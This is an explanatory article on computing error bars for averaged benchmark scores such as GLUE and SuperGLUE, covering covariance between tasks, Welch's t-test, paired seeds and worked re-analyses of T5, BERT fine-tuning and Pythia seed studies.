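# Error bars for averaged benchmark scores: shared seeds, covariance between tasks and Welch's t-test

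## How the error bar on an averaged score is computed

An averaged benchmark score is the unweighted mean of a model's scores on several tasks. Researchers use these scores to rank models and to judge whether a change in training has helped. Many papers report them with an error bar, a plus-or-minus figure for how far the score could vary. Much of that variation comes from training, because a neural network starts from random initial weights and sees its training examples in a random order. A number called the seed fixes these choices, so changing it gives a new run of the same method with slightly different scores. Reusing a seed does not always reproduce the same scores, because rounding differences on parallel hardware can change a result as much as a new random initialisation does, according to *Error bars*, a set of machine learning course notes from the University of Edinburgh.

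For a single task, the error bar comes directly from the spread of scores across runs. An average over tasks is harder because the scores on all of them often come from the same run, and a run that scores well on one task may also score well on others. This tendency is called covariance, and correlation is covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. Many error bars on averaged scores leave out covariance.

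### GLUE and its average

Most of the cases below concern GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) collects nine existing English tasks that differ in kind, in scoring and most of all in size.

| Task | What the model has to do | Score | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Judge whether a sentence is acceptable English | Matthews correlation | 1,000 |
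| SST-2 | Tell positive from negative film reviews | Accuracy | 1,800 |
| MRPC | Spot paraphrases in news text | Accuracy and F1 | 1,700 |
| STS-B | Rate how similar two sentences are | Pearson and Spearman correlation | 1,400 |
| QQP | Spot Quora questions with the same meaning | Accuracy and F1 | 391,000 |
| MNLI | Decide whether one sentence entails or contradicts another | Accuracy on two test sections | 20,000 |
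| QNLI | Decide whether a sentence answers a question | Accuracy | 5,400 |
| RTE | Decide whether one sentence entails another | Accuracy | 3,000 |
| WNLI | Work out what a pronoun refers to | Accuracy | 146 |

F1 combines false alarms and misses into one measure, and the Matthews correlation scores yes-or-no judgements so that uninformed guessing earns zero. When a task has two measures, the GLUE website averages them first and then takes the plain mean over tasks. The strongest baseline in the original paper scored 33.6 on CoLA, 90.4 on SST-2 and in between on the rest. Its nine task scores, after the averaging within tasks, add up to 630.25, and dividing by nine gives the paper's overall score of 70.0.

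Every task therefore has the same weight, whatever the size of its test set. One WNLI question changes the WNLI score by 0.68 points and the GLUE average by almost 0.08 points, while one QQP question has almost no effect. Small test sets also make scores noisier, which is a source of error separate from the seed.

WNLI is also unusual because its development set, the labelled examples that researchers use while building a system, shares sentences with the training set in a way that makes a model that memorises the training examples get the development examples wrong. No baseline in the original paper beat the 65.1% scored by always giving the most common answer. Some later papers leave WNLI out and average the other eight tasks. *Improving Self-supervised Pre-training via a Fully-Explored Masked Language Model* (2020), for example, lists eight tasks, with development sets ranging from 276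 examples for RTE to 40,000 for QQP. Scoring conventions also vary. *GRADIEND* (2025) uses F1 alone for MRPC and Spearman correlation alone for STS-B. "GLUE scores" from different papers can therefore be different quantities, and an error bar for one may not suit another.

The original GLUE table has no error bars. Wang and colleagues trained each model three times and evaluated the run that did best on the development sets. For models trained on one task at a time, they chose the best run for each task separately, so the average does not come from any single run.

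### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

*On Losses for Modern Language Models* (2020) reports the standard deviation (SD) of the averaged GLUE score across five independent trainings of each of three models: 0.198, 0.222 and 0.273. The largest SD, 0.273, describes the spread of single runs, so it indicates how far the next run is likely to land from the average run. Adding more runs makes the SD more reliable but does not make it systematically smaller.

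The standard error (SE) measures the uncertainty of the mean over runs. If n runs are independent and each has variance σ² (the square of the SD), their sum has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², so the mean has variance σ²/n and its SE is σ/√n. With five runs, an SD of 0.273 gives an SE of 0.122.

A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that would capture the true mean in 95% of repeats of the whole experiment. It extends about 1.96 SEs either side of the mean in large samples, and further in small ones because the SD is estimated from only a few runs. The multiplier comes from the t distribution and depends on the degrees of freedom, the amount of independent information behind the SD, which is n − 1 for n runs. With five runs there are four degrees of freedom and the multiplier is 2.78, so the interval here is the mean ± 0.34.

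The same five runs can appear in print as ± 0.27, ± 0.12 or ± 0.34, and papers do not always identify the quantity. The choice matters most with few seeds. Motulsky (2014), in *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics*, notes that the mean ± one SE is a 68% interval in large samples but only a 58% interval when n is 3. When n is 5, it is a 63% interval.

Five runs on eight tasks produce forty scores but only five repeats of the experiment, so n is 5. Motulsky asks authors to state exactly what they counted when they give a sample size, and this matters for averaged scores.

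### The variance of a mean of task scores

Let T be the number of tasks. In any one run, the averaged score misses its long-run value by the mean of T deviations, one from each task. Squaring that mean gives T squared deviations and T(T − 1) products of deviations on two different tasks, all divided by T². In the long run, a squared deviation averages out to the variance of its task, and a product averages out to the covariance of its two tasks. So:

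Variance of the averaged score = (1/T²) × [sum of the T variances + 2 × sum of the covariances over all pairs of tasks]

*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) gives a more general form of the identity, with a weight for each task. It also points out that when tasks are positively correlated, the variance calculated by assuming independence is a lower bound on the true variance.

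The zero-covariance SD leaves out the covariances between tasks. It is calculated by adding up the squared per-task SDs, taking the square root and dividing by T, the number of tasks. With eight tasks, this keeps the eight variance terms but drops 56 covariance terms, because each of the 28 pairs of tasks counts twice.

The size of the error is easiest to see when every task has the same SD, σ, and every pair has the same correlation, r. The formula then reduces to (σ²/T) × [1 + (T − 1)r]. The zero-covariance SD is σ/√T, and to get the true SD one must multiply it by

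√(1 + (T − 1)r)

For eight tasks this inflation factor is 1.30 at r = 0.1, 1.76 at r = 0.3 and 2.83 at r = 1. Even a correlation of 0.1, which is weak by most standards, should make the error bar 30% wider. At r = 1 the tasks are perfectly correlated, so averaging over them removes no noise. As T grows, the SD of the average approaches σ√r instead of zero. At r = 0.3 this limit is 55% of the SD of a single task.

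If runs that do well on one task tend to do badly on others, the deviations partly cancel and the zero-covariance SD is too large. With eight tasks and r = −0.1, the true SD is only 0.55 times the zero-covariance SD. A correlation common to all pairs cannot fall below −1/(T − 1), because the variance of the average would then be negative. This limit is −1 for two tasks and −0.14 for eight.

Real tasks have unequal SDs, which reduces the inflation. Suppose that one of eight tasks has an SD of 3 points, the other seven have SDs of 0.3, and every correlation is 0.3. The inflation factor is 1.23, compared with 1.76 for equal SDs, because one task supplies most of the variance and no other task is as noisy. For a given positive r, the factor is largest when all the SDs are equal. GLUE has noisy small tasks, such as CoLA, and *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text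 Transformer* (2019), which introduced the T5 model, notes that they make averaged scores harder to compare.

### One table, two calculations

This table shows invented scores for one method run with the same four seeds on each of three tasks.

| Seed | Task A | Task B | Task C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 70 | 90 | 80 |
| 2 | 82 | 71 | 93 | 82 |
| 3 | 81 | 73 | 92 | 82 |
| 4 | 85 | 74 | 93 | 84 |
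| Mean | 82 | 72 | 92 | 82 |
| SD | 2.16 | 1.83 | 1.41 | 1.63 |

The directly measured SD is calculated from the last column alone. The four averages differ from their mean of 82 by −2, 0, 0 and 2. The squared differences add up to 8, and dividing by n − 1 = 3 gives a variance of 2.67 and an SD of 1.63.

The zero-covariance SD uses only the variances in the bottom row of the task columns, which are 4.67, 3.33 and 2.00. They add up to 10, so the SD is √10/3 = 1.05. The directly measured SD is 1.55 times as large. The gap comes entirely from the covariances, which are 3.00 for A and B, 2.33 for A and C, and 1.67 for B and C. Twice their sum is 14, and (10 + 14)/9 = 2.67, which matches the directly measured variance.

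Reversing the order of task B's scores, so that seed 1 scores 74 and seed 4 scores 70, leaves every per-task mean and SD unchanged, and the zero-covariance SD is still 1.05. But the averages become 81.3, 82.7, 81.3 and 82.7, and their SD drops to 0.77. The same per-task SDs can therefore give quite different error bars, either larger or smaller than the zero-covariance figure.

The agreement between the two routes to 2.67 is no accident of the numbers. Write d(i, j) for the deviation of run i on task j from that task's mean over the n runs. The sample variance of the per-run averages is

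1/(n − 1) × Σᵢ [(1/T) × Σⱼ d(i, j)]²

Multiplying out the square and changing the order of the sums gives

(1/T²) × Σⱼ Σₖ [1/(n − 1) × Σᵢ d(i, j) × d(i, k)]

The expression in the last square brackets is the sample covariance of tasks j and k, or the sample variance when j and k are the same task. The directly measured SD therefore includes every sample covariance exactly, for any data. Authors who have kept their per-seed scores can compute it by averaging within each run first, without assuming anything about how the tasks relate, but the runs must be independent of one another.

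The zero-covariance SD can still be useful, because an SD measured directly from a few seeds is very noisy. With five seeds and normally distributed scores, the 95% confidence interval for the true SD runs from 0.60 to 2.87 times the measured value. If the tasks are uncorrelated, combining their separate SDs gives a steadier estimate. With three seeds and eight equally noisy tasks, the combined estimate has 16 degrees of freedom instead of 2, which reduces the multiplier for a 95% interval from 4.30 to 2.12. This gain requires covariances close to zero, and three seeds are far too few to check that.

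### When authors need the assumption

Often the per-seed scores are no longer available, leaving only a table of means and SDs. The zero-covariance SD is then a guess, but if no covariance is negative, the true SD lies between that value and the plain mean of the per-task SDs, which is what perfect correlation would give.

*ZeroMAG* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for adding further body signals to models of brain recordings. With one base model, the SDs over five seeds on nine datasets range from 0.42 to 1.72. The zero-covariance SD of the nine-dataset average is 0.31, and the upper bound is 0.85, nearly three times as much. For a separate batch of experiments, the paper reports an SD of 0.71 for the nine-dataset average itself. If the per-dataset SDs were the same in both batches, this would correspond to a common correlation of about 0.65. That assumption is doubtful, since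 the method averaged 70.0 in one batch and 73.4 in the other, but the estimate still gives some reason to avoid using 0.31.

Authors also fall back on the formula when the tasks had different seeds or different numbers of runs, because there is then no run whose scores can be averaged across tasks. The SE of the averaged score is √(Σ s²/n) / T, where the sum is over the T tasks and s and n are the SD and the number of runs for each task. If the runs for different tasks are truly separate, the design guarantees zero covariance, so authors don't have to assume it. The design no longer guarantees this when the runs share an earlier stage of training that also varies, such as the pretraining of the general model that researchers later fine-tune, or adapt, to each task.

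Using the same seed for two tasks does not by itself make their results correlated. Suppose one fixed pretrained model is fine-tuned separately on RTE and MNLI, with seed 42 both times. The random number generator starts from the same state, but it shuffles 2,500 training examples for RTE and 393,000 different ones for MNLI. RTE has two possible answers and MNLI three, so even the new output layers have different shapes. There is no obvious reason why a seed that gives a lucky order for RTE would also give one for MNLI. Correlation is plausible when the seed changes something the tasks share, such as the weights of a model pretrained anew with each seed, or a single network trained on all the tasks together. Even then, the size of the correlation has to be measured.

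### Comparing two methods with Welch's t-test

The error bar on a score is usually used to compare that score with another. When the runs of two methods are independent, the variance of the difference between their scores is the sum of the two variances, so the difference is noisier than either score. *On Losses for Modern Language Models* prints in bold every averaged GLUE score that is at least two SDs, or 0.55 points, above its baseline. If two equally good models each have one run, and each score has an SD of 0.273, the difference between the scores has an SD of √2 × 0.273 = 0.39. A lead of 0.55 is only 1.4 times this SD, and chance alone would produce a lead at least that large about 8% of the time.

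Welch's t-test does this comparison for means over several runs and does not require the two methods to have equal variances. Let a be the squared SE of one mean, s₁²/n₁, and b that of the other, s₂²/n₂. In the form that Penn State's *Lesson 11* gives, the test statistic is

t = (difference between the two means) / √(a + b)

and the degrees of freedom are

(a + b)² / [a²/(n₁ − 1) + b²/(n₂ − 1)]

The p-value is the probability of getting a t at least as far from zero as the observed one if the two methods had the same true mean and the test's assumptions held. It is not the probability that the methods are equally good, and it does not measure the size of the difference.

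A Penn State example uses survey data to compare the fastest speeds that 34 male and 29 female students had ever driven. The test has 55 degrees of freedom, and its t of 3.54 is well above the 5% threshold of 2.00. Benchmark comparisons have far less data. With three seeds for each method, the degrees of freedom lie between 2 and 4, and the threshold falls from 4.30 at 2 degrees of freedom to 2.78 at 4.

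When assuming zero covariance shrinks both SDs by the same factor, it raises t by that factor and leaves the degrees of freedom unchanged, which can lead to false claims of significance. Suppose a second invented method averages 84.5 over four seeds of its own, with the same variances and covariances as the method in the table. The directly measured SDs give t = 2.17 with 6 degrees of freedom and p = 0.07, while the zero-covariance SDs give t = 3.35 and p = 0.015. With five seeds per method, eight equally noisy tasks and a correlation of 0.3 between tasks, a t computed from zero-covariance SDs would have to reach 4.06, rather than the usual 2.31, to correspond to a correct p-value of 0.05.

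Averaged scores remain noisy even when the test used to compare them is correct. *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions* (2018) applied Welch's test to repeated runs of two approaches that did not differ. After averaging ten scores for each approach, one comparison in twenty still showed a gap of at least 0.26 F1 points for finding names in English text and at least 1.39 points for detecting events.

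### Covariance between methods

Welch's test treats the runs of the two methods as independent. If both methods use the same seeds, their scores may be correlated, and this is a different covariance from the one between tasks. It concerns two methods on the same seed, and it enters the variance of their difference with a minus sign:

Variance of the difference = variance of method 1 + variance of method 2 − 2 × covariance of the two methods

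Positive covariance between tasks widens the error bar on an average, but positive covariance between methods narrows the error bar on their difference. A paired comparison subtracts the methods' scores seed by seed and takes the SD of the differences. If the methods have equal SDs and correlation ρ, its SE is √(1 − ρ) times that of an unpaired comparison, or about 0.71 times at ρ = 0.5. Averaging over tasks within each seed before subtracting accounts for both covariances in a single SD.

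Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, simulated an economy in which an AI system learned a tax policy with or without a universal basic income. Over 22 shared seeds, the correlations between the two versions ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one setting, the basic income lowered a standard index of wealth inequality by 0.039. The paired 95% interval ran from −0.052 to −0.027, while the unpaired interval ran from −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. Sharma suggests that each seed leads the simulation to one of a few tax regimes, and that the basic income barely changes that regime.

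Other experiments may not show such correlations, and negative ones make a paired comparison less precise than one with independent seeds. For the ZeroMAG experiments, Wang and colleagues report both the SDs of the competing versions and the SDs of their seed-by-seed differences, so the correlations can be calculated. The full method has an SD of 0.71, and a version without information on the individual subject has an SD of 0.41. If the two were independent, their difference would have an SD of 0.82. The reported SD is 0.72, which implies a correlation of about 0.26. Across all eight such comparisons, the correlations range from −0.23 to 0.26, and three are negative. Five seeds are too few to distinguish any of them from zero.

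Sharma's statement that pairing at zero correlation involves no loss of efficiency is right for the variance, but pairing also reduces the degrees of freedom, which matters when there are few seeds. Five paired differences leave 4 degrees of freedom, against up to 8 for two independent groups of five, so the multiplier for a 95% interval rises from 2.31 to 2.78. The paired interval is then typically shorter only if the correlation between methods exceeds roughly 0.31, and none of the eight ZeroMAG comparisons reaches that. With 22 seeds, the effect almost disappears.

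## T5: the assumption checked against repeated runs

Checking the zero-covariance assumption requires the SD of every task and the SD of the average, both from the same runs. Colin Raffel and colleagues at Google reported both in 2019, in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*. Their model, T5, produces text for every task. Given two sentences from MNLI, for example, it writes "entailment" or one of the other labels. The paper compares dozens of ways to build and train such a model, mostly by their averages on GLUE and on SuperGLUE, a harder successor with eight tasks.

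### Ten runs of one baseline

Raffel and colleagues judged it too expensive to repeat every experiment, so they repeated only the baseline, training it ten times from scratch with new initial weights and a new data order each time. They assumed that its standard deviations also applied to every variant. In each repeat, they pretrained the model on web text for 524,288 steps and then fine-tuned it for 262,144 steps. They combined the training sets of all the GLUE tasks for fine-tuning, and did the same for SuperGLUE. The eight GLUE scores of a repeat therefore share one pretraining run and one fine-tuning run, so a lucky seed could raise them together.

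Checkpoint selection may have weakened that link. The team saved a checkpoint every 5,000 steps and picked the best one for each task separately, using the same validation examples that supplied the reported scores. An average can combine a CoLA score from early in fine-tuning with an RTE score from late in the same run. If scores on all tasks dipped at the same point, this selection would hide the dip.

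The ten repeats also changed both seeds at once, so their SDs do not show how much variation came from each stage. Fine-tuning seeds can matter on their own. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found considerable variation between them on many GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks.

### The GLUE average

If we first average the scores within any task that has two scores, as the GLUE website does, the mean over the eight tasks other than WNLI is exactly the printed baseline mean of 83.28.

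For tasks with two scores, the full results table gives an SD for each score but not for their mean. F1 and accuracy come from the same predictions, so they should be almost perfectly correlated, as should the two correlations for STS-B. The calculation below treats each pair as perfectly correlated, which makes the SD of the task score the mean of the two printed SDs. MNLI's two scores come from different examples, but its contribution is too small for this to matter.

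| GLUE task | Printed SDs | SD of task score | Squared | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 1.393 | 1.393 | 1.940 | 42% |
| CoLA | 1.111 | 1.111 | 1.234 | 27% |
| MRPC | 0.729, 1.019 | 0.874 | 0.764 | 17% |
| SST-2 | 0.569 | 0.569 | 0.324 | 7% |
| STS-B | 0.374, 0.418 | 0.396 | 0.157 | 3% |
| QNLI | 0.361 | 0.361 | 0.130 | 3% |
| MNLI | 0.291, 0.231 | 0.261 | 0.068 | 1% |
| QQP | 0.108, 0.070 | 0.089 | 0.008 | 0.2% |

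The squares add up to 4.63. The square root is 2.15, and dividing by eight gives a zero-covariance SD of 0.269. The directly measured SD is 0.235, 13% lower. Positive covariance would have made it larger than 0.269.

The treatment of paired scores does not explain the gap. If the two scores of each task were unrelated, the zero-covariance SD would be 0.254, still above the measured value.

### The SuperGLUE average

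The same convention reproduces the SuperGLUE baseline mean of 71.36.

| SuperGLUE task | What the model has to do | Printed SDs | SD of task score | Squared | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB | Judge whether a text entails a statement | 3.237, 2.560 | 2.899 | 8.401 | 36% |
| COPA | Choose the likelier cause or effect | 2.741 | 2.741 | 7.513 | 32% |
| WSC | Work out what a pronoun refers to | 2.029 | 2.029 | 4.117 | 18% |
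| RTE | Same task as in GLUE | 1.228 | 1.228 | 1.508 | 6% |
| MultiRC | Answer questions about a paragraph | 0.716, 1.011 | 0.864 | 0.746 | 3% |
| WiC | Tell whether a word has the same sense twice | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.723 | 3% |
| ReCoRD | Answer questions about news articles | 0.370, 0.379 | 0.375 | 0.140 | 0.6% |
| BoolQ | Answer yes-or-no questions | 0.365 | 0.365 | 0.133 | 0.6% |

The squared SDs add up to 23.28, so the SD of the average with zero covariance is 4.83/8 = 0.603. The measured SD is 0.416, 31% lower. Treating the paired scores as unrelated lowers the calculated SD only to 0.541.

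### The correlations these figures imply

The average correlation between tasks can be calculated from the variance formula. For GLUE, multiplying the measured variance by T² = 64 gives 3.53. The task variances add up to 4.63, so the covariance terms must add up to −1.09. If every pair of tasks were perfectly correlated, those terms would add up to the square of the summed SDs minus the sum of the squared SDs, which is 5.054² − 4.63 = 20.92. The implied average correlation is therefore −1.09/20.92 = −0.05. For SuperGLUE, the same steps give −12.21/105.5 = −0.12.

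Both are weighted averages in which noisy tasks count most. The pair of CoLA and RTE, one of 28 in GLUE, carries 15% of the weight, and the pair of CB and COPA carries 15% in SuperGLUE.

Ten runs are too few to distinguish either value from zero. If the tasks were truly uncorrelated and their scores normally distributed, the implied correlation would have an SE of about 0.09 on both benchmarks, which puts the two estimates 0.6 and 1.3 SEs below zero. The SDs are also rough, since an SD from ten runs has a relative uncertainty of about 24% by the approximation in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025).

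Moderate positive correlations are harder to rule out for GLUE than for SuperGLUE. The 95% confidence interval for the true SD of the GLUE average is 0.16 to 0.43. If we treat the per-task SDs as exact, this corresponds to correlations between −0.14 and 0.34, compared with −0.17 to 0.13 for SuperGLUE. Both sets of scores come from the same ten pretrained models, so the two benchmarks are not independent checks.

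So the T5 runs show no sign that the zero-covariance SD is too small, even though the tasks shared their runs. A plausible reason is that much of the noise comes from a limited number of borderline questions, and there is no obvious reason for luck on those to carry over from one task to another. CB has only 56 validation examples, so one question is worth 1.8 points of accuracy. Its accuracy SD would be about the observed 2.560 if the model answered about eight of the 56 by tossing a coin in each run and the rest the same way every time. For COPA, the equivalent is about 30 coin tosses in 100 questions.

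*AgentLens* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a test of AI coding agents. Over five runs of one model, the overall quality index had an SD of 0.94 on a 100-point scale, and the largest part of its variance came from whether the agent's work passed formal verification. Of 32 test points, 15 passed every time, one failed every time and 16 changed from run to run. The paper calls these 16 a small set, though they are half of the total.

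Anyone who repeats a benchmark can report the figures for this check without extra runs, but how they summarise the within-task SDs matters. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a test of engineering design by AI agents, reports the SD of the aggregate score over three runs and, separately, the mean of the within-task SDs. Dividing that mean by √T gives only a lower limit for the zero-covariance SD, and this limit can be far too low when a few tasks are much noisier than the rest. For SuperGLUE, the limit would be 0.50, while the zero-covariance SD is 0.603.

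### A few small tasks supply most of the noise

RTE and CoLA account for 69% of the summed variance in GLUE, and CB and COPA account for 68% in SuperGLUE. QQP, which has the largest development set in GLUE, contributes less than 1/200 as much variance as RTE. The same concentration occurs beyond older language benchmarks. When *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) ran one AI system five more times on 29 scientific prediction tasks, four tasks accounted for 71% of the within-task sum of squares.

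Raffel and colleagues say that the SD is below 1% of the baseline score on most tasks, with CoLA, CB and COPA as exceptions. CB's F1, for instance, has a mean of 91.22 and an SD of 3.237. Their warning that such noise makes averaged scores harder to compare also applies to other tasks. RTE, the largest source of variance in the GLUE average, has an SD of 1.8% of its score, and six of the eight SuperGLUE tasks exceed 1%.

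Small tasks can also account for most of a real difference between models. In one variant, Raffel and colleagues deleted words from the pretraining text without marking the gaps, and the GLUE average rose by 1.16 points. CoLA rose by 6.20 points, which adds 0.78 to the average, and RTE rose by 3.14, which adds 0.39. The changes on the other six tasks cancel out almost exactly. The CoLA gain is 5.6 times that task's SD, too large to attribute to the seed, and they offer the sensible explanation that noticing a missing word is close to judging whether a sentence is grammatical. But a gain on one task is not a general improvement, and the same variant lost 2.69 points on SuperGLUE, nearly half of them from ten COPA questions.

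Pretraining on Wikipedia and books instead of general web text raised the SuperGLUE average by 1.88 points. Raffel and colleagues attribute almost all of the rise to MultiRC, where the share of questions answered exactly right went from 25.78% to 50.93%. In the full results, however, MultiRC's F1 fell from 66.13 to 51.59, so its combined score rose by only 5.3 points and added 0.66 to the average. CB, COPA, RTE and WSC together added 1.35, although none of the four moved by as much as two of its own SDs.

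### The two-SD rule

In each results table, the T5 paper bolds every score within two standard deviations of the best. A variant therefore counts as clearly worse when it trails the best by more than 0.47 points on GLUE or 0.83 on SuperGLUE.

Welch's t-test cannot be applied to these gaps because it needs a variance from each side, and each variant has only one run. A t-test is possible only under the team's assumption that every variant has the baseline's SD, s. The SE of the difference between a variant's single run and the mean of the ten baseline runs is then s√(1 + 1/10) = 1.05s, and with 9 degrees of freedom the 5% threshold for t is 2.26. For the difference between two variants with one run each, the SE rises to √2 × s.

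| Criterion | Gap in SDs | GLUE points | SuperGLUE points |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5's bold-type rule | 2.00 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| t-test, one run against the ten-run baseline | 2.37 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| t-test, one run against one run | 3.20 | 0.75 | 1.33 |

The rule is somewhat lenient for comparing a variant with the baseline and much too lenient for comparing two variants. A gap of exactly two SDs has a p-value of about 0.09 in the first case and 0.19 in the second. In the paper, a variant whose encoder and decoder share parameters scored 82.81 on GLUE, which is 0.47, or exactly two SDs, below the baseline.

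Comparing every score with the best in the table makes false alarms even more likely. If five variants are equally good and each is run once, the lowest score has about a 62% chance of falling more than two SDs below the highest.

The choice between the two kinds of SD can decide whether a result is significant. Raffel and colleagues write that hiding text in spans averaging three words "slightly (but significantly)" outperforms their baseline method on most benchmarks other than translation. With the measured SDs, the gain is significant on three of the four non-translation benchmarks. The t-statistic is 5.6 for CNN/Daily Mail, a summarisation task, and 2.7 for both SuperGLUE and the question-answering test SQuAD. The GLUE gain of 0.21 has a t of only 0.9.

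The SuperGLUE gain of 1.17 points is the one whose significance depends on the covariance between tasks. With the zero-covariance SD of 0.603, its t falls to 1.85 and its p-value rises to about 0.07, even though that SD pools information from eight tasks and has about 33 degrees of freedom instead of 9. The measured SD of 0.416 is the right one if runs that do well on some SuperGLUE tasks tend to do badly on others. If it is low by chance, the gain is no longer significant at the 5% level. CB and COPA account for 0.84 of the 1.17 points, which corresponds to fewer than two extra correct answers on CB and fewer than four on COPA. The average gain on the other six tasks is 0.44 points, with a zero-covariance SD of 0.45.

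## BERT fine-tuning and MosaicBERT: how shared runs make task scores move together

The ten T5 runs shared their training across tasks, yet their scores showed no positive covariance. Covariance between tasks depends on which random choices vary between runs and how much each choice affects more than one task. Researchers usually fine-tune a separate copy of BERT, a language model from 2018, for each task, so a lucky fine-tuning run mostly helps one task. A lucky pretraining run could help them all.

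### One initialisation, four tasks

In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) varied only the fine-tuning seeds. Every run started from the same pretrained BERT, with 340 million weights, and added a new output layer of 2,048 random weights. On each of three small GLUE tasks (MRPC, RTE and CoLA), they combined 25 initialisations of that layer with 25 orders of the training data, for 625 runs per task. On the larger SST-2 they used 15 of each, for 225 runs. The seeds mattered a great deal. The best RTE run scored 77.3, while earlier papers had reported about 70 for the same model.

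For each initialisation, they calculated the SD across data orders, then averaged these SDs. If that average is well below the overall SD, initialisation matters. One minus the squared ratio of the average SD to the overall SD is roughly the share of the variance that initialisation explains by itself. The same calculation works for data order.

| Task | Overall SD, in points | Share from initialisation | Share from data order |
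|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 6.1 | 10% | 6% |
| RTE | 6.9 | 9% | 6% |
| CoLA | 10.1 | 21% | 12% |
| SST-2 | 0.28 | 0% | 27% |

Most of the variance therefore comes from the combination of the two seeds. An initialisation that works with one data order may fail with another. The SDs on the three small tasks are so large because some runs failed, scoring about the same as always giving the most common answer.

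All four tasks have two possible answers, so the same 2,048 starting weights fit each one, although different datasets cannot share a data order. Dodge and colleagues found that some initialisations did well on every task. Initialisation 12 ranked first on CoLA and RTE, second on MRPC and third on SST-2. If rankings on the four tasks were unrelated, the chance that at least one initialisation would make the top three on all four would be about 0.5%. They picked this example after seeing the results, which weakens it somewhat, but it is still fair evidence of some positive covariance.

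The evidence for a large covariance between tasks is much weaker. The paper doesn't report correlations between tasks, but the shares in the table limit how large an effect shared initialisation can have. If initialisation explains shares p and q of the variance on two tasks, using the same initialisation for both can create a correlation of at most √(pq), even if the same initialisations are good for both. This maximum is 0.09 for MRPC and RTE, 0.13 for RTE and CoLA, 0.14 for MRPC and CoLA, and about zero for any pair that includes SST-2. If every correlation were at its maximum, the SD of the four-task average would be only 11% higher than with zero covariance.

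Even the effect of initialisation within a task is less certain than it looks. Dodge and colleagues compared the best and worst initialisations on each task and got a p-value below 0.05 on all of them. But the best and worst of 25 initialisations will differ by chance, since they are the most extreme of 300 possible pairs. After a strict correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of pairs, the effect is significant only on MRPC.

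The pretrained model turns every input into a list of 1,024 numbers, which the new layer combines into a score for each answer. A plausible explanation for the effect is that some starting weights for that layer suit the list whatever the task, perhaps by making training less likely to fail. Dodge and colleagues left the explanation to future work. The effect should be weaker still on the full benchmark, because MNLI and STS-B need output layers of other shapes.

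### Five and ten seeds on GLUE and SuperGLUE

Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, looked for good seeds across more tasks. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an improved version of BERT, with five seeds on 13 GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks, partly to test a popular belief that seed 42 works best. A colour chart of the scores showed no seed that was better everywhere. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a correlation of 0.1 would not be visible in a colour chart of five seeds. Zhou and colleagues also had only one run per seed and task, whereas Dodge and colleagues averaged each initialisation over 15 or 25 data orders, which removes much of the other noise.

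The published version of the study, by Bui, Savova and Wang (2025), uses ten seeds and adds a larger model, Llama3.2-3B, fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains only a small set of weights. Both versions label the spread "VAR", but the formula takes a square root, so the figures are standard deviations.

| Task | RoBERTa-large, 5 seeds | RoBERTa-large, 10 seeds | Llama3.2-3B, 10 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
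| MRPC | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| QNLI | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| QQP | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| SST-2 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| RTE (GLUE) | 0.47 | 1.48 | 3.34 |
| CoLA | 0.64 | 1.32 | 0.88 |
| STS-B | 0.30 | – | – |
| BoolQ | 0.24 | 7.35 | 1.62 |
| CB | 1.10 | 3.95 | 2.03 |
| RTE (SuperGLUE) | 18.22 | 16.67 | 2.77 |
| MultiRC | 12.21 | 13.30 | 0.57 |
| WiC | 2.83 | 2.77 | 1.58 |
| COPA | 12.83 | 16.83 | 5.17 |

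A score's SD depends on the whole training procedure as well as the task. Both benchmarks include the same RTE task, but its SD over five seeds was 0.47 in one set-up and 18.22 in the other. One difference was the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step and was twice as high in the SuperGLUE set-up.

Neither version reports the SD of an average or a correlation between tasks, and the published one omits the colour chart. Assuming zero covariance between tasks, the ten-seed SDs for RoBERTa-large give an SD of 0.38 for the average of the six GLUE tasks and 4.76 for the average of the six SuperGLUE tasks. Perfect correlation would raise these to 0.78 and 10.1. The lower figures are probably close to the true SDs, because each task had its own fine-tuning runs from a fixed pretrained model. They exclude any random variation from pretraining.

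### Luck in pretraining

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence that a shared pretraining run makes task scores move together. They assembled ten training runs, each with a different seed, at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. They tested the models on four tasks without fine-tuning, rescaled each task's scores to an SD of 1 across the ten seeds, and averaged the four.

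The variance of such an average would be 0.25 if the tasks were uncorrelated and 1 if they were perfectly correlated. In general it is (1 + 3r)/4, where r is the mean correlation between tasks, so we can calculate r from the reported variances.

| Model size (parameters) | Variance of the average | Implied mean correlation | True SD relative to zero-covariance SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 0.65 | 0.53 | 1.61 |
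| 31 million | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.83 |
| 70 million | 0.71 | 0.61 | 1.69 |
| 160 million | 0.58 | 0.44 | 1.52 |
| 410 million | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.98 |

With ten sets of uncorrelated, normally distributed scores, the implied correlation would have an SE of about 0.14, so all five values are more than three SEs above zero. The largest value, at 410 million parameters, is probably due in large part to two of the ten seeds, which had sudden spikes in training loss and ended with poor scores. The correlations at the other sizes do not depend on runs like these.

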